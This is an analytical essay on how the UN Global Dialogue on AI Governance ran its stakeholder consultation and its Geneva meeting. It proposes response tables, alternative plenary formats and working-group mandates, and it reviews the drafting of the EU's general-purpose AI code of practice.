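The co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue held their first stakeholder consultation in New Delhi in February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit. They circulated a roadmap on 28 February and held an online meeting on 18 March, according to the United Nations invitation (2026). The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, notes in *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that a letter of the same date also asked for written input. The written process closed on 30 April, about six weeks later. Regional and thematic meetings ran alongside it, including one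 at UNESCO's headquarters on 17 April.

The 1,532 written submissions came from every UN regional group. Aneja and Gupta report that civil society was the largest group of senders and that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. More than three quarters of the world's people live on those two continents, so they may still have been underrepresented relative to their population.

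Governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, but this split is hard to interpret. People could tick up to four of the seven subjects but could not rank them, so a group's first priority was presumably the subject its members ticked most often. Someone who ticked four at random would pick any given subject 57% of the time, so a subject could lead without being many people's main concern. The published accounts give the order but no percentages, so readers can't tell how much governments and the other groups differed.

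IT-Online (2026), a South African technology news site, describes continuity as an area of consensus because respondents in more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for the process to continue after July. The other respondents did not necessarily disagree, since the consultation had no direct question about continuity. The request was easy to grant because the General Assembly had already scheduled the New York meeting.

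### Asking about a choice that is still open

In the March letter, the co-chairs asked for proposals on the themes and structure of the Geneva meeting. On 1 April, two weeks into the six-week consultation, they published their draft note with the four thematic clusters and a timetable for both days. People could now respond to a plan, but the consultation form predated it and had no question about it. The Centre for Communication Governance, at the National Law University Delhi, pointed this out in a joint submission and added its support for the clusters under a question about something else. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, limited the suggestions on format to ones that would fit the published structure.

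The questions were also broad. One asked what role the Dialogue could play in advancing international cooperation, and another asked which outcomes would make it a success. At least eight questions invited answers of up to 300 words. If everyone had used the full limit, the answers would have totalled about 3.7 million words, or 245 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The organisers had less than ten weeks between the deadline and the meeting.

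A question is answerable if two people could give conflicting replies and the drafters would act differently depending on which reply they accepted. For the common understandings, the co-chairs could publish a list of candidate priority areas and ask respondents which one they would remove, what is missing, and what evidence supports the change. Respondents would write less, and staff could compare the answers.

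Six weeks is workable for an organisation with policy staff, but short for a coalition that has to translate the questions and consult its members. About 3 billion people speak none of the UN's six official languages, according to the Centre for Communication Governance. Davies says online consultations miss communities that don't use AI but feel its effects on their jobs or schools, and recommends working through local organisations that can reach them. These organisations could hold a discussion in the local language and send in a summary or recording.

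The deadline also has to leave time for replies. A call open from 15 January to 1 March 2027 would give people six weeks to write and the co-chairs nine weeks to reply before the New York meeting.

### Counting proposals instead of submissions

The number of submissions is a poor measure of support, because one organisation can join several submissions and one submission can represent many organisations. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) sent a submission on behalf of many groups, including the Media Foundation for West Africa, Paradigm Initiative and Tech Global Institute. The first two also joined four other groups in a separate submission, according to Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026). CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* reports that Tech Global Institute also sent its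 own. None of this is improper, but the total of 1,532 submissions counts some groups more than once and others only as a fraction of a submission. The United Nations calls the submissions "unique" but does not define the word.

Organised campaigns can distort the count much further. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Staff can detect identical letters with simple software, but a language model can now reword a letter thousands of times at little cost. Grouping submissions by what they ask for works for both identical and reworded letters, because the request stays the same.

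In a hypothetical consultation, a secretariat receives 1,500 submissions, each with one main proposal, and staff find 200 distinct proposals among them. One campaign letter asking for the forum to continue accounts for 600 of the submissions.

| Result | Distinct proposals | Submissions that made them |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 24 (12%) | 720 (48%) |
| Adapted | 46 (23%) | 330 (22%) |
| Refused with reasons | 100 (50%) | 405 (27%) |
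| Unanswered | 30 (15%) | 45 (3%) |
| Total | 200 | 1,500 |

The secretariat adopted only 12% of the proposals and ignored 15%, yet it could truthfully announce that it had adopted the requests in almost half of all submissions and left only 3% unanswered. The campaign letter causes most of the difference in the first row. If staff count the letter once, the share of submissions with an adopted request falls from 48% to 13%.

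The 30 unanswered proposals deserve the closest look. If they cover a random mix of subjects, the staff probably ran out of time. If 25 of them ask for penalties on companies or limits on government surveillance, the co-chairs were probably avoiding a dispute.

The response table should list how many separate organisations support each proposal, counting each organisation once however many coalitions it belongs to. Delegations will want to know this, because a proposal from 80 independent organisations in 40 countries is likely to have wider support than a proposal from one. For technical claims, evidence matters more than support, since a single engineer may be right about a flaw in a test that everyone else has missed.

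### What a response table contains

A response table is a published list of the proposals received, what the organisers did with each, and why. These four invented rows could come from a consultation on the common understandings:

| Proposal | Support | Decision | Reason and place in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the reporting of AI incidents a priority area | 14 organisations, 9 countries | Adopted | Fills a gap in the first draft; new point 3 |
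| Require developers to publish all safety tests | 22 organisations, 15 countries | Adapted | Full results could help attackers; point 5 asks for summaries |
| Add rules on autonomous weapons | 31 organisations, 20 countries | Refused | The mandate covers only non-military AI |
| Set penalties for hiding an incident | 6 organisations, 5 countries | Unanswered | None |

A good reason for rejecting a proposal shows the person who made it what would have to change for it to be accepted. Whoever submitted the second proposal could reply with a safe way to publish full results, but "Noted with appreciation" would give them nothing to address. Staff should also keep the blank rows in the table, because otherwise outsiders cannot find out which proposals the co-chairs left aside.

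The work is manageable. At two hours per proposal, 200 proposals would take 400 hours, or two and a half weeks for four people. Grouping the submissions takes longer. A language model could produce a first grouping, as long as staff check a sample by hand and let authors report missing proposals.

The record for Geneva is much less specific. The United Nations posted the submissions on its website, and its FAQ says they informed the agenda and the co-chairs' approach. The FAQ attributes the four clusters to "feedback from Member States", whereas the co-chairs' draft note credits input from governments, stakeholders and the UN system. Neither document links a specific proposal to a specific decision.

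Two of the four cluster titles changed between the draft and the later version on the United Nations website. "Responsible and interoperable approaches" to safety became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", and the cluster on AI's implications gained the words "ethical", "linguistic" and "technical". Both changes brought the titles closer to the General Assembly's resolution. Stakeholders may have asked for these changes, but a diplomat who wanted to stay close to the agreed text would have asked for them too. The seven subjects stayed in the same clusters.

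Some outsiders may have had a more direct role. The American University of Paris' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that two of the university's professors, invited to the UNESCO meeting, helped identify the main topics and draft the co-chairs' summary. It does not describe their specific contributions. A response table should also cover advice from invited experts, because otherwise the influence of the best-connected advisers would be the hardest to trace.

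### Where decision-makers have to answer

US federal agencies have a stronger duty. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that plans a binding rule normally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and explain the final version. Courts have interpreted this as requiring the agency to respond to significant comments, roughly those that would require a change to the rule if they were correct. The agency does not have to answer each letter separately, so one reply can cover every letter that makes the same argument.

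Courts can enforce the duty by stopping a rule when the agency ignores a serious point. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended enforcement of a federal air-pollution plan against the states and companies that had challenged it. Commenters had asked whether the plan's requirements would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the majority found that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not answered adequately.

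Critics of this system point out that agencies spend years preparing for lawsuits. An agency may also settle its position before publishing a proposal, because a final rule that differs too much from the proposal can require another round of comments. The agency then gives reasons to defend a decision it has already made. Even so, opponents can test the reasons it publishes.

No court could enforce such a duty on the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change responds to comments without court enforcement. It published more than 78,000 review comments on its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, along with the authors' responses. Review editors check that authors have considered every substantive comment. Sending 200 replies would be a modest commitment by comparison. The co-chairs could promise these replies when they open the call,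 so that failing to answer would at least break a commitment they had made.

### The sounding board of the WSIS+20 review

The UN tried a lighter method in 2025, during the 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20). The two ambassadors leading the review set up a board of about ten people from outside government to help them digest stakeholders' views. Under UN DESA's *Terms of Reference (ToR) WSIS+20 Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board (IMSB)* (2025), members were to turn contributions into "actionable advice" but could not negotiate. They came from two advisory bodies of the Internet Governance Forum but served in a personal capacity.

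The Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board's *IMSB Notes and Reflections on the 29 July 2025 Multistakeholder Consultation* (2025) sorts the comments from an online consultation into 15 themes for the ambassadors, who were about to write the first full draft. It reports that "many" speakers want environmental sustainability to run through the whole WSIS programme, while "specific speakers" want a right to repair devices. These labels avoid false precision about a self-selected group, but "many" could mean 12 speakers or 60, and some of them may belong to the same coalition.

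The board then commented on each new draft. In the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board's *Reflections on the WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025), members welcomed the use of stakeholders' input and asked for transcripts, observer access to all preparatory meetings and fewer closed sessions. At a session on 8 December, they invited paragraph-by-paragraph comments on the second revision, according to CADE's *IMSB-led Virtual Stakeholder Consultation on Rev2* (2025). That format makes comments easy to trace, but the General Assembly adopted the final text on 17 December, which left little time for new ideas.

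In its final report, the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board (2026) counted 24 working meetings, six public office hours and only four meetings with the ambassadors. Stakeholders who answered a survey broadly welcomed the board, but several wanted to know how the drafters used its advice, and some suggested formal written responses. The board had organised the input well, but nobody was required to respond to it. The review's secretariat supported similar boards elsewhere, with more frequent meetings and more members from the Global South, including small island states.

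In *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation*, Hickock (2026) recommended that the Global Dialogue learn from this board. The co-chairs could ask a similar group to sort the submissions into proposals, but write and sign the answers themselves. Members would leave their own organisations' proposals to another member, since an adviser with a stake in one proposal may describe a rival one less clearly.

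### "More monologue than dialogue"

According to the Global Network Initiative, the civil society organisations that complained on 8 July of having had no chance to engage also described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The discussion took place in small groups under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what, so it is unclear which consultations they meant or how many people agreed. The complaint is consistent with an April request from Global Partners Digital and its partners for direct exchange between stakeholders instead of one-way speeches.

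The co-chairs spoke at the same event before the groups met, so they were not replying to this complaint. Egriselda López told stakeholders that their involvement "is not an accessory, it is essential" and asked them to help bring in the groups that were missing. Rein Tammsaar pointed to efforts to fund participants who could not afford to travel. IRCAI, a UNESCO-affiliated AI research centre in Slovenia, reports that during the preparations the co-chairs stressed the need for further consultations, written submissions and fundraising. The co-chairs have a good case on access, since they used several formats and reached every region. In these remarks, they did not say whether anyone replied to what people said.

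If 40 people speak for three minutes each, they fill a two-hour meeting and leave no time for replies. The organisers could instead read written statements in advance, group them, and use the meeting to discuss the five or six points on which people disagree. If the co-chairs used the last half hour to explain which arguments had persuaded them, participants would learn more than they would from ten more statements.

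### Citizens' assemblies and the Citizens' Track

Submissions come from people who choose to send them, most of whom represent an organisation with a position. A citizens' assembly reaches other people by selecting members of the public by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear experts with different views, discuss the question over several days and make recommendations.

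The Citizens' Track is a proposal to connect public discussions to the Global Dialogue. In the submission by Davies, its supporters ask the UN to identify questions that need public debate and invite assemblies around the world to report to the 2027 meeting. The assemblies would connect to the formal process through "docking points", including input to the agenda beforehand and slots in the main programme. A standing mechanism would track how the public's input shaped the discussions and report back to participants. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), supporters at a session in Geneva set out to help hundreds of community assemblies.

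Davies lists several precedents. A Global Citizens' Assembly linked to the 2025 climate conference chose 100 people by lottery, and they spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. Alongside the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, a People's Panel followed the debates for four days and questioned experts at a side event. In 2025, more than 1,000 students in the UK discussed generative AI in classrooms over six weeks, and Davies credits them with changes to the government's standards for schools. This is the strongest claim of influence among the precedents, but it comes from an organisation that presents the project as its own work.

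Community assemblies can meet in their own language and adapt to local customs, but people who volunteer to discuss AI may not resemble their neighbours. Choosing members by lottery reduces that problem, though a small group is still an imprecise sample. An assembly of 100 people drawn at random from the whole world has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including nobody from a community that makes up 1% of humanity. Such an assembly's recommendations are better evidence of what people conclude after hearing the arguments than of how many people hold each view.

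Organisers can also steer an assembly through the question they set and the experts they choose, so they should publish the briefing material and the selection method. Some governments will object that they already represent their citizens. Others do not allow free public discussion, so assemblies would be missing where people have the least say.

Decision-makers' promises beforehand heavily influence what happens to the recommendations. When Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, it required the government to respond to each recommendation. The 99 members recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined their report, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without a filter", but he rejected some and the government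 weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

A slot on the programme in New York would make the Citizens' Track visible, but by then the agenda would be fixed and most delegations would have their instructions. Recommendations from assemblies that report by 1 March could be answered in the same response table as the written submissions. Assemblies that need longer could aim for the Compact review in September, if the co-chairs agree now to pass on their reports.

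## Planning a plenary that does more than hear statements

Written consultations can run for weeks, but a two-day meeting has only a few hours when everyone is in the same room. Organisers have to decide which tasks need that time and which they can handle in writing or give to a smaller group.

### What a large meeting does well and badly

A plenary is the right place to set priorities, because every government has to live with the choice and can object before the co-chairs settle it. It can also bring disagreement into the open. A minister who opposes binding rules has to defend that position in front of the countries that want them, and stakeholders can hold the minister to it later. Once members agree on a priority, they can mandate a smaller group to work on it, then question the group in plenary before anyone relies on its results.

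Large groups are bad at drafting text. If each of 193 governments spoke for one minute about a single sentence, that would take three hours and 13 minutes. Delegates also find it harder to trade concessions while other governments and their own press are watching.

Plenaries are also bad at technical judgement. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the Geneva discussion on safety, records Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company, describing an attempt to match the rules of different jurisdictions. Both the EU's AI Act and the international standards body ISO ask for transparency. Ahmed said that for ISO this means a model whose behaviour people can explain, while under the Act it means evidence such as system logs. Infosys used an AI model to try to match the rules and found that it had to compare individual controls two or three levels down. A plenary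 can learn from this that shared vocabulary is not enough, but it should ask specialists to compare the controls because it cannot do so in three-minute speeches.

### How the Geneva timetable changed

The co-chairs' draft note of April 2026 and the final programme contain the same parts but give them different shares of the time. The final times come from an Internet Society event listing, *HYBRID 6-7 JUL 05:00 UTC*.

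| Part of the programme | Draft, April | Final, July |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing ceremonies | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Government statements | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Plenaries shared by governments and stakeholders | 4 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Scientific Panel's report | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Discussion of other AI initiatives | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Thematic discussions, two at a time | 2 slots of 2 hours | 2 slots of 3 hours |
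| Total | 14 hours | 16 hours |

In the draft, the shared plenaries had 90 minutes more than the government statements, but by July they had an hour less. The organisers dropped a one-hour exchange called "Shaping the way forward" and cut the Dialogue of Dialogues from two hours to 90 minutes. Stakeholders could follow the government segments but not speak in them.

The longer thematic discussions partly made up for this, because stakeholders could speak there. But the organisers held them two at a time, so nobody could attend more than half of them, and a one-person delegation had to choose between the discussions on safety and human rights.

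### Three minutes for each government

Individual governments had three minutes each to speak. Heads of state and government, their deputies and speakers for groups of countries had five, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the transcript of the first day's plenary. Microphones switched off automatically when the time ran out, cutting off Kenya's cabinet secretary and the Republic of Congo's foreign minister mid-sentence.

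At three minutes each, statements from all 163 delegations would take 489 minutes. The two government segments, of 120 and 90 minutes, had room for at most 70, and fewer in practice. Twenty-nine speakers took the floor in the first segment, including 11 leaders, deputies or group representatives entitled to five minutes. If everyone had used their full time, speeches would have filled 109 of the 120 minutes, leaving about 23 seconds per speaker for the chair's introduction and the walk to the lectern.

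The second segment continued with the same list the next afternoon. If each speaker had three minutes and the changeovers took as long as before, the segment could hold about 26 more speakers. The total would be 55, or a third of the delegations. The others could email a statement or try to speak in a thematic discussion.

National statements have some value. Botswana's minister had the same three minutes as China's, which is rare in AI policy. Statements also put positions on record, and outsiders have used them to compare how governments treat human rights. Ministers may be more willing to travel if they have a speaking slot. But 3.5 hours of statements left governments no time to ask each other what they meant.

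### The hours for stakeholders and scientists

The stakeholder segment on the first day lasted about an hour. The co-chairs opened it to anyone who raised a hand, and five people spoke for up to three minutes each. Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth-led non-profit, asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand and counted perhaps 10 or 15 people. A speaker from the Global Cities Hub, which connects local governments with international organisations, complained that local governments were not part of the discussion. One co-chair immediately replied that the process had excluded no one, and hoped that more groups would join before the second Dialogue.

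The last speaker, from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, asked the panel that followed what obligations funders and vendors should have so that a health ministry still owns and runs its AI system in ten years. The moderator then put a prepared question to each of the five panellists. Kate Kallot of Amini AI happened to describe a possible answer to the foundation's question. Her company's contracts with governments require it to train local staff and hand over the system, usually within two to three years. Nobody made the connection or asked whether other vendors should accept the same duty.

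More than 1,000 stakeholder organisations came to Geneva. Giving each of them three minutes would take over 50 hours, so they cannot all speak, but organisers can choose whether the few who do get a reply.

In its draft note, the United Nations also planned for member states and stakeholders to respond to the presentations during the Scientific Panel's hour. In Geneva, nine Panel members presented the Panel's findings, but the session closed without a question from the floor.

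Delegates had plenty to ask about. The Panel's working group on security reported that attacks on AI coding agents had succeeded up to 84% of the time in some studies, and a delegate might have asked how realistic those attacks were. The economics group cited evidence that relative employment had fallen among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, but that there was almost no effect in Denmark. A delegate from a country where most people work informally would have good reason to ask whether either result applies there.

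### The thematic discussions and their co-chairs

Each thematic discussion had government and stakeholder co-chairs, whose role was to help design it, moderate the exchange, and balance participation across regions and groups, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*.

Gabon's digital minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, co-chaired the discussion on AI's opportunities with Rashid Khan, co-founder of the AI company Yellow.ai. Dominic Smith, Trinidad and Tobago's minister for public administration and AI, co-chaired the one on AI divides with Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the one on safety with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI. The Internet Society listing did not include the co-chairs of the human rights discussion.

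According to the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, Khan asked speakers to "bring us specifics" about what had worked in their country or sector and under what conditions. That is a better prompt than an invitation to share perspectives, because others can check the answers and ask whether the same approach would work for them. It would have been more useful a month earlier, before speakers had written their remarks.

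### Did speakers answer one another?

In the safety discussion, the co-chairs alternated between governments and other participants. Of the 31 people on the list, 21 spoke. They came from ten governments, two UN bodies and nine other organisations, so the mixed order produced a fairly even balance. The recording lasts two hours and 55 minutes. If all 31 had spoken, the session would have overrun or the co-chairs would have had to cut something.

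None of the 21 speakers asked another speaker a question, though a few built on earlier remarks. The Universal Postal Union, for example, agreed with the panel that principles such as transparency need to be defined more precisely. Latvia endorsed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, after a UN official had proposed linking them across borders.

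Speakers disagreed about how far countries should share AI rules, but no one commented on the disagreements. Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the EU's data protection authority, compared AI to civil aviation and wanted the same basic safety rules everywhere. Brazil said interoperability should not restrict a state's right to set its own regulations, and Pakistan worried that the rules of a few countries would bind the rest. An academic from Mexico asked for legally binding minimum standards, while Australia preferred shared principles that countries apply flexibly.

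These positions may be compatible, because a short list of binding rules could leave countries free to decide everything else. To find out, someone would have had to ask which rules belong on the list, who would write them and whether they would be binding. Governments will need those answers when they negotiate the common understandings.

The panels came closer to a debate. Ahmed objected to having developers build governance into each AI application from the start, because he thought the rules change too fast. He wanted a separate set of policies that software enforces while the application runs. But the panel had only 25 minutes for five people, and the moderator had to cut everyone off before anyone could reply.

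The organisers did make room for one exchange, asking participants to turn to a stranger and spend four minutes agreeing on a single priority for the co-chairs to report. At the end, participants wrote their priorities on Post-it notes and handed them in at the door. The exchange took about 2% of the session and gave everyone in the room a chance to speak. It would be worth repeating if the organisers then published the notes, so that participants could see which priorities came up most often.

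Two interventions show how a point can reach the closing remarks or be left out. A speaker for an Indian research centre said he was replacing a colleague who could not get a visa at such short notice. Finlay acknowledged this immediately and included visas in her conclusions. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video and media, asked governments for a working group on content authenticity, which the civil society coalitions also propose. Bogantes Zamora's closing list included content authenticity, but neither co-chair mentioned the proposed working group.

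### What the safety co-chairs asked for afterwards

In September 2026, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora recommended setting up a formal channel from the Scientific Panel into the Dialogue's negotiations before May, because scientists and diplomats have no structured way to talk to each other. They also asked the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

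Besides the trust fund for travel, they propose that a small group of countries test cross-border sandboxes, as financial regulators already do through the Global Financial Innovation Network. They also propose that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

Both co-chairs had already called for a baseline in their opening remarks, before anyone else spoke. Bogantes Zamora wanted governments to advance shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting. Finlay wanted a shared baseline of good practice and a way to track progress against it. Many later speakers asked for something similar, so the idea may well have had wide support. But a person who opens a session, closes it and reports on it has more influence over its apparent conclusions than anyone who speaks for three minutes. This makes thematic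 co-chairing a more substantive role than it looks on the programme, and strengthens the case for asking co-chairs to declare their interests.

### Other formats and what they cost

Six months before Geneva, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) warned in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* against two days of scripted national statements. They proposed a few set questions for each subject, short interventions and moderated exchanges to find out where governments agree and differ. They reasoned in part that delegates can be candid when nobody is negotiating. That will be less true in New York, where the co-chairs also have to secure common understandings, so delegates may keep closer to their instructions.

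Organisers could take written statements as read, entering them in the record without anyone reading them aloud. This would free all 3.5 hours, but ministers might stay at home if they had no chance to speak. As a compromise, organisers could publish the full statements and give every delegation one minute, from its seat, to name its main priority. With ten seconds between speakers, all 163 delegations would finish in about 190 minutes, less than the government segments took in Geneva. A minute allows around 130 words, so speakers would have to leave out their national achievements.

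Group statements save time only if the members don't also make their own. In Geneva, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 countries, and ran out of time after five minutes. Lesotho endorsed that statement and the African Group's, then made its own. Groups also have to leave out anything their members disagree on, as the Group of 77 apparently did with human rights.

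A mixed speaking order takes no extra time, and it prevents ministers from leaving before stakeholders begin. Some governments will resist it because the highest-ranking speakers normally go first at UN meetings. As the safety discussion showed, it also does little to make people respond to each other.

Questions to the Scientific Panel would be easier to arrange. If nine presenters took three minutes each, 33 minutes of the hour would remain, enough for 11 questions with one minute to ask each and two to answer. The co-chairs could collect questions in writing beforehand and group similar ones, so that a small mission's question has the same chance of being asked as a large one's. Governments may press scientists to endorse a policy. The chair should step in when that happens, because the Panel's job is to assess evidence, not prescribe policy.

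The most demanding format is a short round of responses to an option paper, which sets out the choices on one disputed question in a page or two. For the dispute over minimum safety rules, the options might be a voluntary baseline, a common baseline that each country writes into its own law, or a binding international agreement. Speakers would have 90 seconds to choose one, give their main reason and say what would change their mind. The chair would then ask speakers on opposite sides to answer each other.

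Whoever writes the options paper can steer the result by leaving out an option. A government and a stakeholder with different views should therefore write it together, and speakers should be free to reject all the options. Delegations would need the paper at least four weeks ahead to get instructions from their capitals. Some will still refuse to choose in public, but the co-chairs would learn which governments are undecided before they draft the common understandings.

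These formats would fit into the time used in Geneva, where government statements, shared plenaries and the Panel's report took seven hours (420 minutes). One-minute statements would take 190 minutes and the Panel's report 60, leaving 170 minutes for two option rounds of 85 minutes each. Each round could open with a five-minute introduction to the paper. Twenty-five speakers, alternating between governments and stakeholders, would then need about 42 minutes, followed by 30 minutes of replies and eight minutes for the chair to list what remains in dispute.

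Presidents and prime ministers are unlikely to accept a one-minute speaking limit. If 11 speakers again had five minutes each instead of one, their statements would take 44 more minutes, about half of one option round. The co-chairs could instead offer leaders places in the opening ceremony, or shorten the second round.

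## Setting up working groups that must deliver something

A plenary can reveal a dispute over AI rules, but a smaller group has to compare the texts, test wording and draft something governments can use. A working group's mandate is its written instruction to do this.

### Nine decisions in a mandate

The question comes first because the other decisions depend on it. Members will know when they have answered "Which facts should every report of an AI incident contain?", but they could discuss a subject like "AI safety" for years.

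A working group's product needs a set format and a maximum length. Members asked only for "recommendations" can settle on general advice that offends nobody, but a two-page form requires them to decide which facts to leave out. The format also determines how much they must agree on. They can present three rival positions in an options paper, but they have to agree on the instructions in a test method, because nobody can use one that contradicts itself.

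The recipient should be a named person or body with the authority to use the product. If a group addresses its work to "the international community", everyone can leave the reply to someone else. Organisers can then set the deadline by counting back from the date of the recipient's decision. If delegations need four weeks to get instructions from their capitals, a paper that arrives a week before the meeting is too late to affect those instructions.

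Members should include people who know the subject, people who would have to carry out the result and people it would affect. It is better to keep the group small and let everyone else comment on a draft, because a group of 12 contains 66 pairs of people who may have to settle a difference, while a group of 50 contains 1,225. Equal numbers of seats do not guarantee balance, because a company can give its member a team of lawyers, while a charity's member may be doing the work in the evenings.

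Organisers can choose chairs for their independence or their authority. An academic with no stake in the result has less reason to favour one side but cannot commit a government. A diplomat can bring the group's product into negotiations but may have instructions about its contents. If a diplomat and a stakeholder co-chair the group, each can check the other.

Two or three members should draft the text, because a dozen people cannot edit a sentence together. Drafters have more influence than other members, so the mandate should require them to publish each important change and the reason for it. Governments can safely give drafters more freedom when the drafters' interests are closer to their own.

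The mandate must also specify what happens when members disagree. Under a consensus rule, any member who prefers the status quo can preserve it by rejecting every draft. If members vote, the outcome depends on how the organisers distributed the seats. An advisory group can avoid both problems by submitting the main text and letting members who object attach their own wording and reasons.

The last decision is what the recipient owes the group. The recipient can promise to announce by a certain date what it will do with the product and why, though it can't reasonably promise to adopt the product unseen. Busy people are more likely to volunteer if they know this in advance.

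### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The closest test of a large plenary with working groups took place in the European Union in 2024 and 2025. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. Legislators left the details to a code of practice, a voluntary document that shows companies one way to comply. Torchio and Goodger (2025) point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that no EU law regulates how to write such a code, so the European Commission had wide discretion over the procedure.

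Legislators had nevertheless settled the mandate's question, deadline and recipients. The code had to explain how companies could meet their obligations under the Act, and it was due by 2 May 2025. It would go to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, and the AI Board, where member states sit. Both had to assess whether it was adequate.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They divided into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

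The 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, so they had a substantive role. Everyone else had a consultative role and could comment in meetings or in writing. This let a thousand people contribute without all of them editing the text, but participants had to trust the chairs to weigh their comments fairly.

The chairs published a first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. They received 354 submissions and issued the second draft on 19 December, three weeks after the comments closed. Reading the submissions at half an hour each would have taken 177 hours. In the opening statement to the second draft, which the European Commission published, the chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. The next comment period lasted almost four weeks, but ran over Christmas and New Year. It brought in 336 submissions.

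The timetable then slipped. The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March. *The AI Act's GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices* (2025) attributes the delay to the chairs' own wishes. The final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

The final code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs said they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

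Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate. Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office promised signatories a one-year grace period for new models and more lenient treatment when it considers fines. A working group's product is more likely to be used when the body receiving it can offer such benefits, which few UN forums can do.

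### The charge of privileged access

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of favouring technology companies. They made their case in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, using interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers.

They objected to the chairs' closed workshops with model developers. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total. In ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Civil society groups did not get their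 own workshop until after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them to expect only minor changes.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes the reply of the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". But the Commission's own account of the process contradicts him. It says that developers had workshops in addition to their place in the plenary, and justifies this by saying that they were the code's main addressees.

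This is a reasonable justification for holding the workshops, since developers know what a safety test costs and whether they can run it, but not for keeping others from learning what the developers said. In the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), officials promised to share the minutes with all plenary participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the minutes never reached them. If that is right, other participants had no chance to correct a company's claim before the chairs relied on it.

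In their July statement, the chairs did not answer the charge. They wrote that they had incorporated feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. In earlier drafts they had stressed their independence, including their lack of financial interests. That makes it less likely that they wanted to help the companies, but an independent chair who hears one side more often may still understand that side's concerns better.

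Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because developers made up less than a tenth of the nearly 400 approved organisations but met the chairs without other stakeholders in the workshops. Developers could also refuse to sign the code. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and a voluntary code without major signatories would achieve little. Developers would have had this advantage even if the Commission had given all participants identical access.

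Torchio and Goodger also heard from working group experts that transparency declined from around the third draft, but they still conclude that the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully. Their brief is not fully independent confirmation of the campaigners' account, because they thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, whose staff Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes. In June 2025, as the text neared completion, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, again accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

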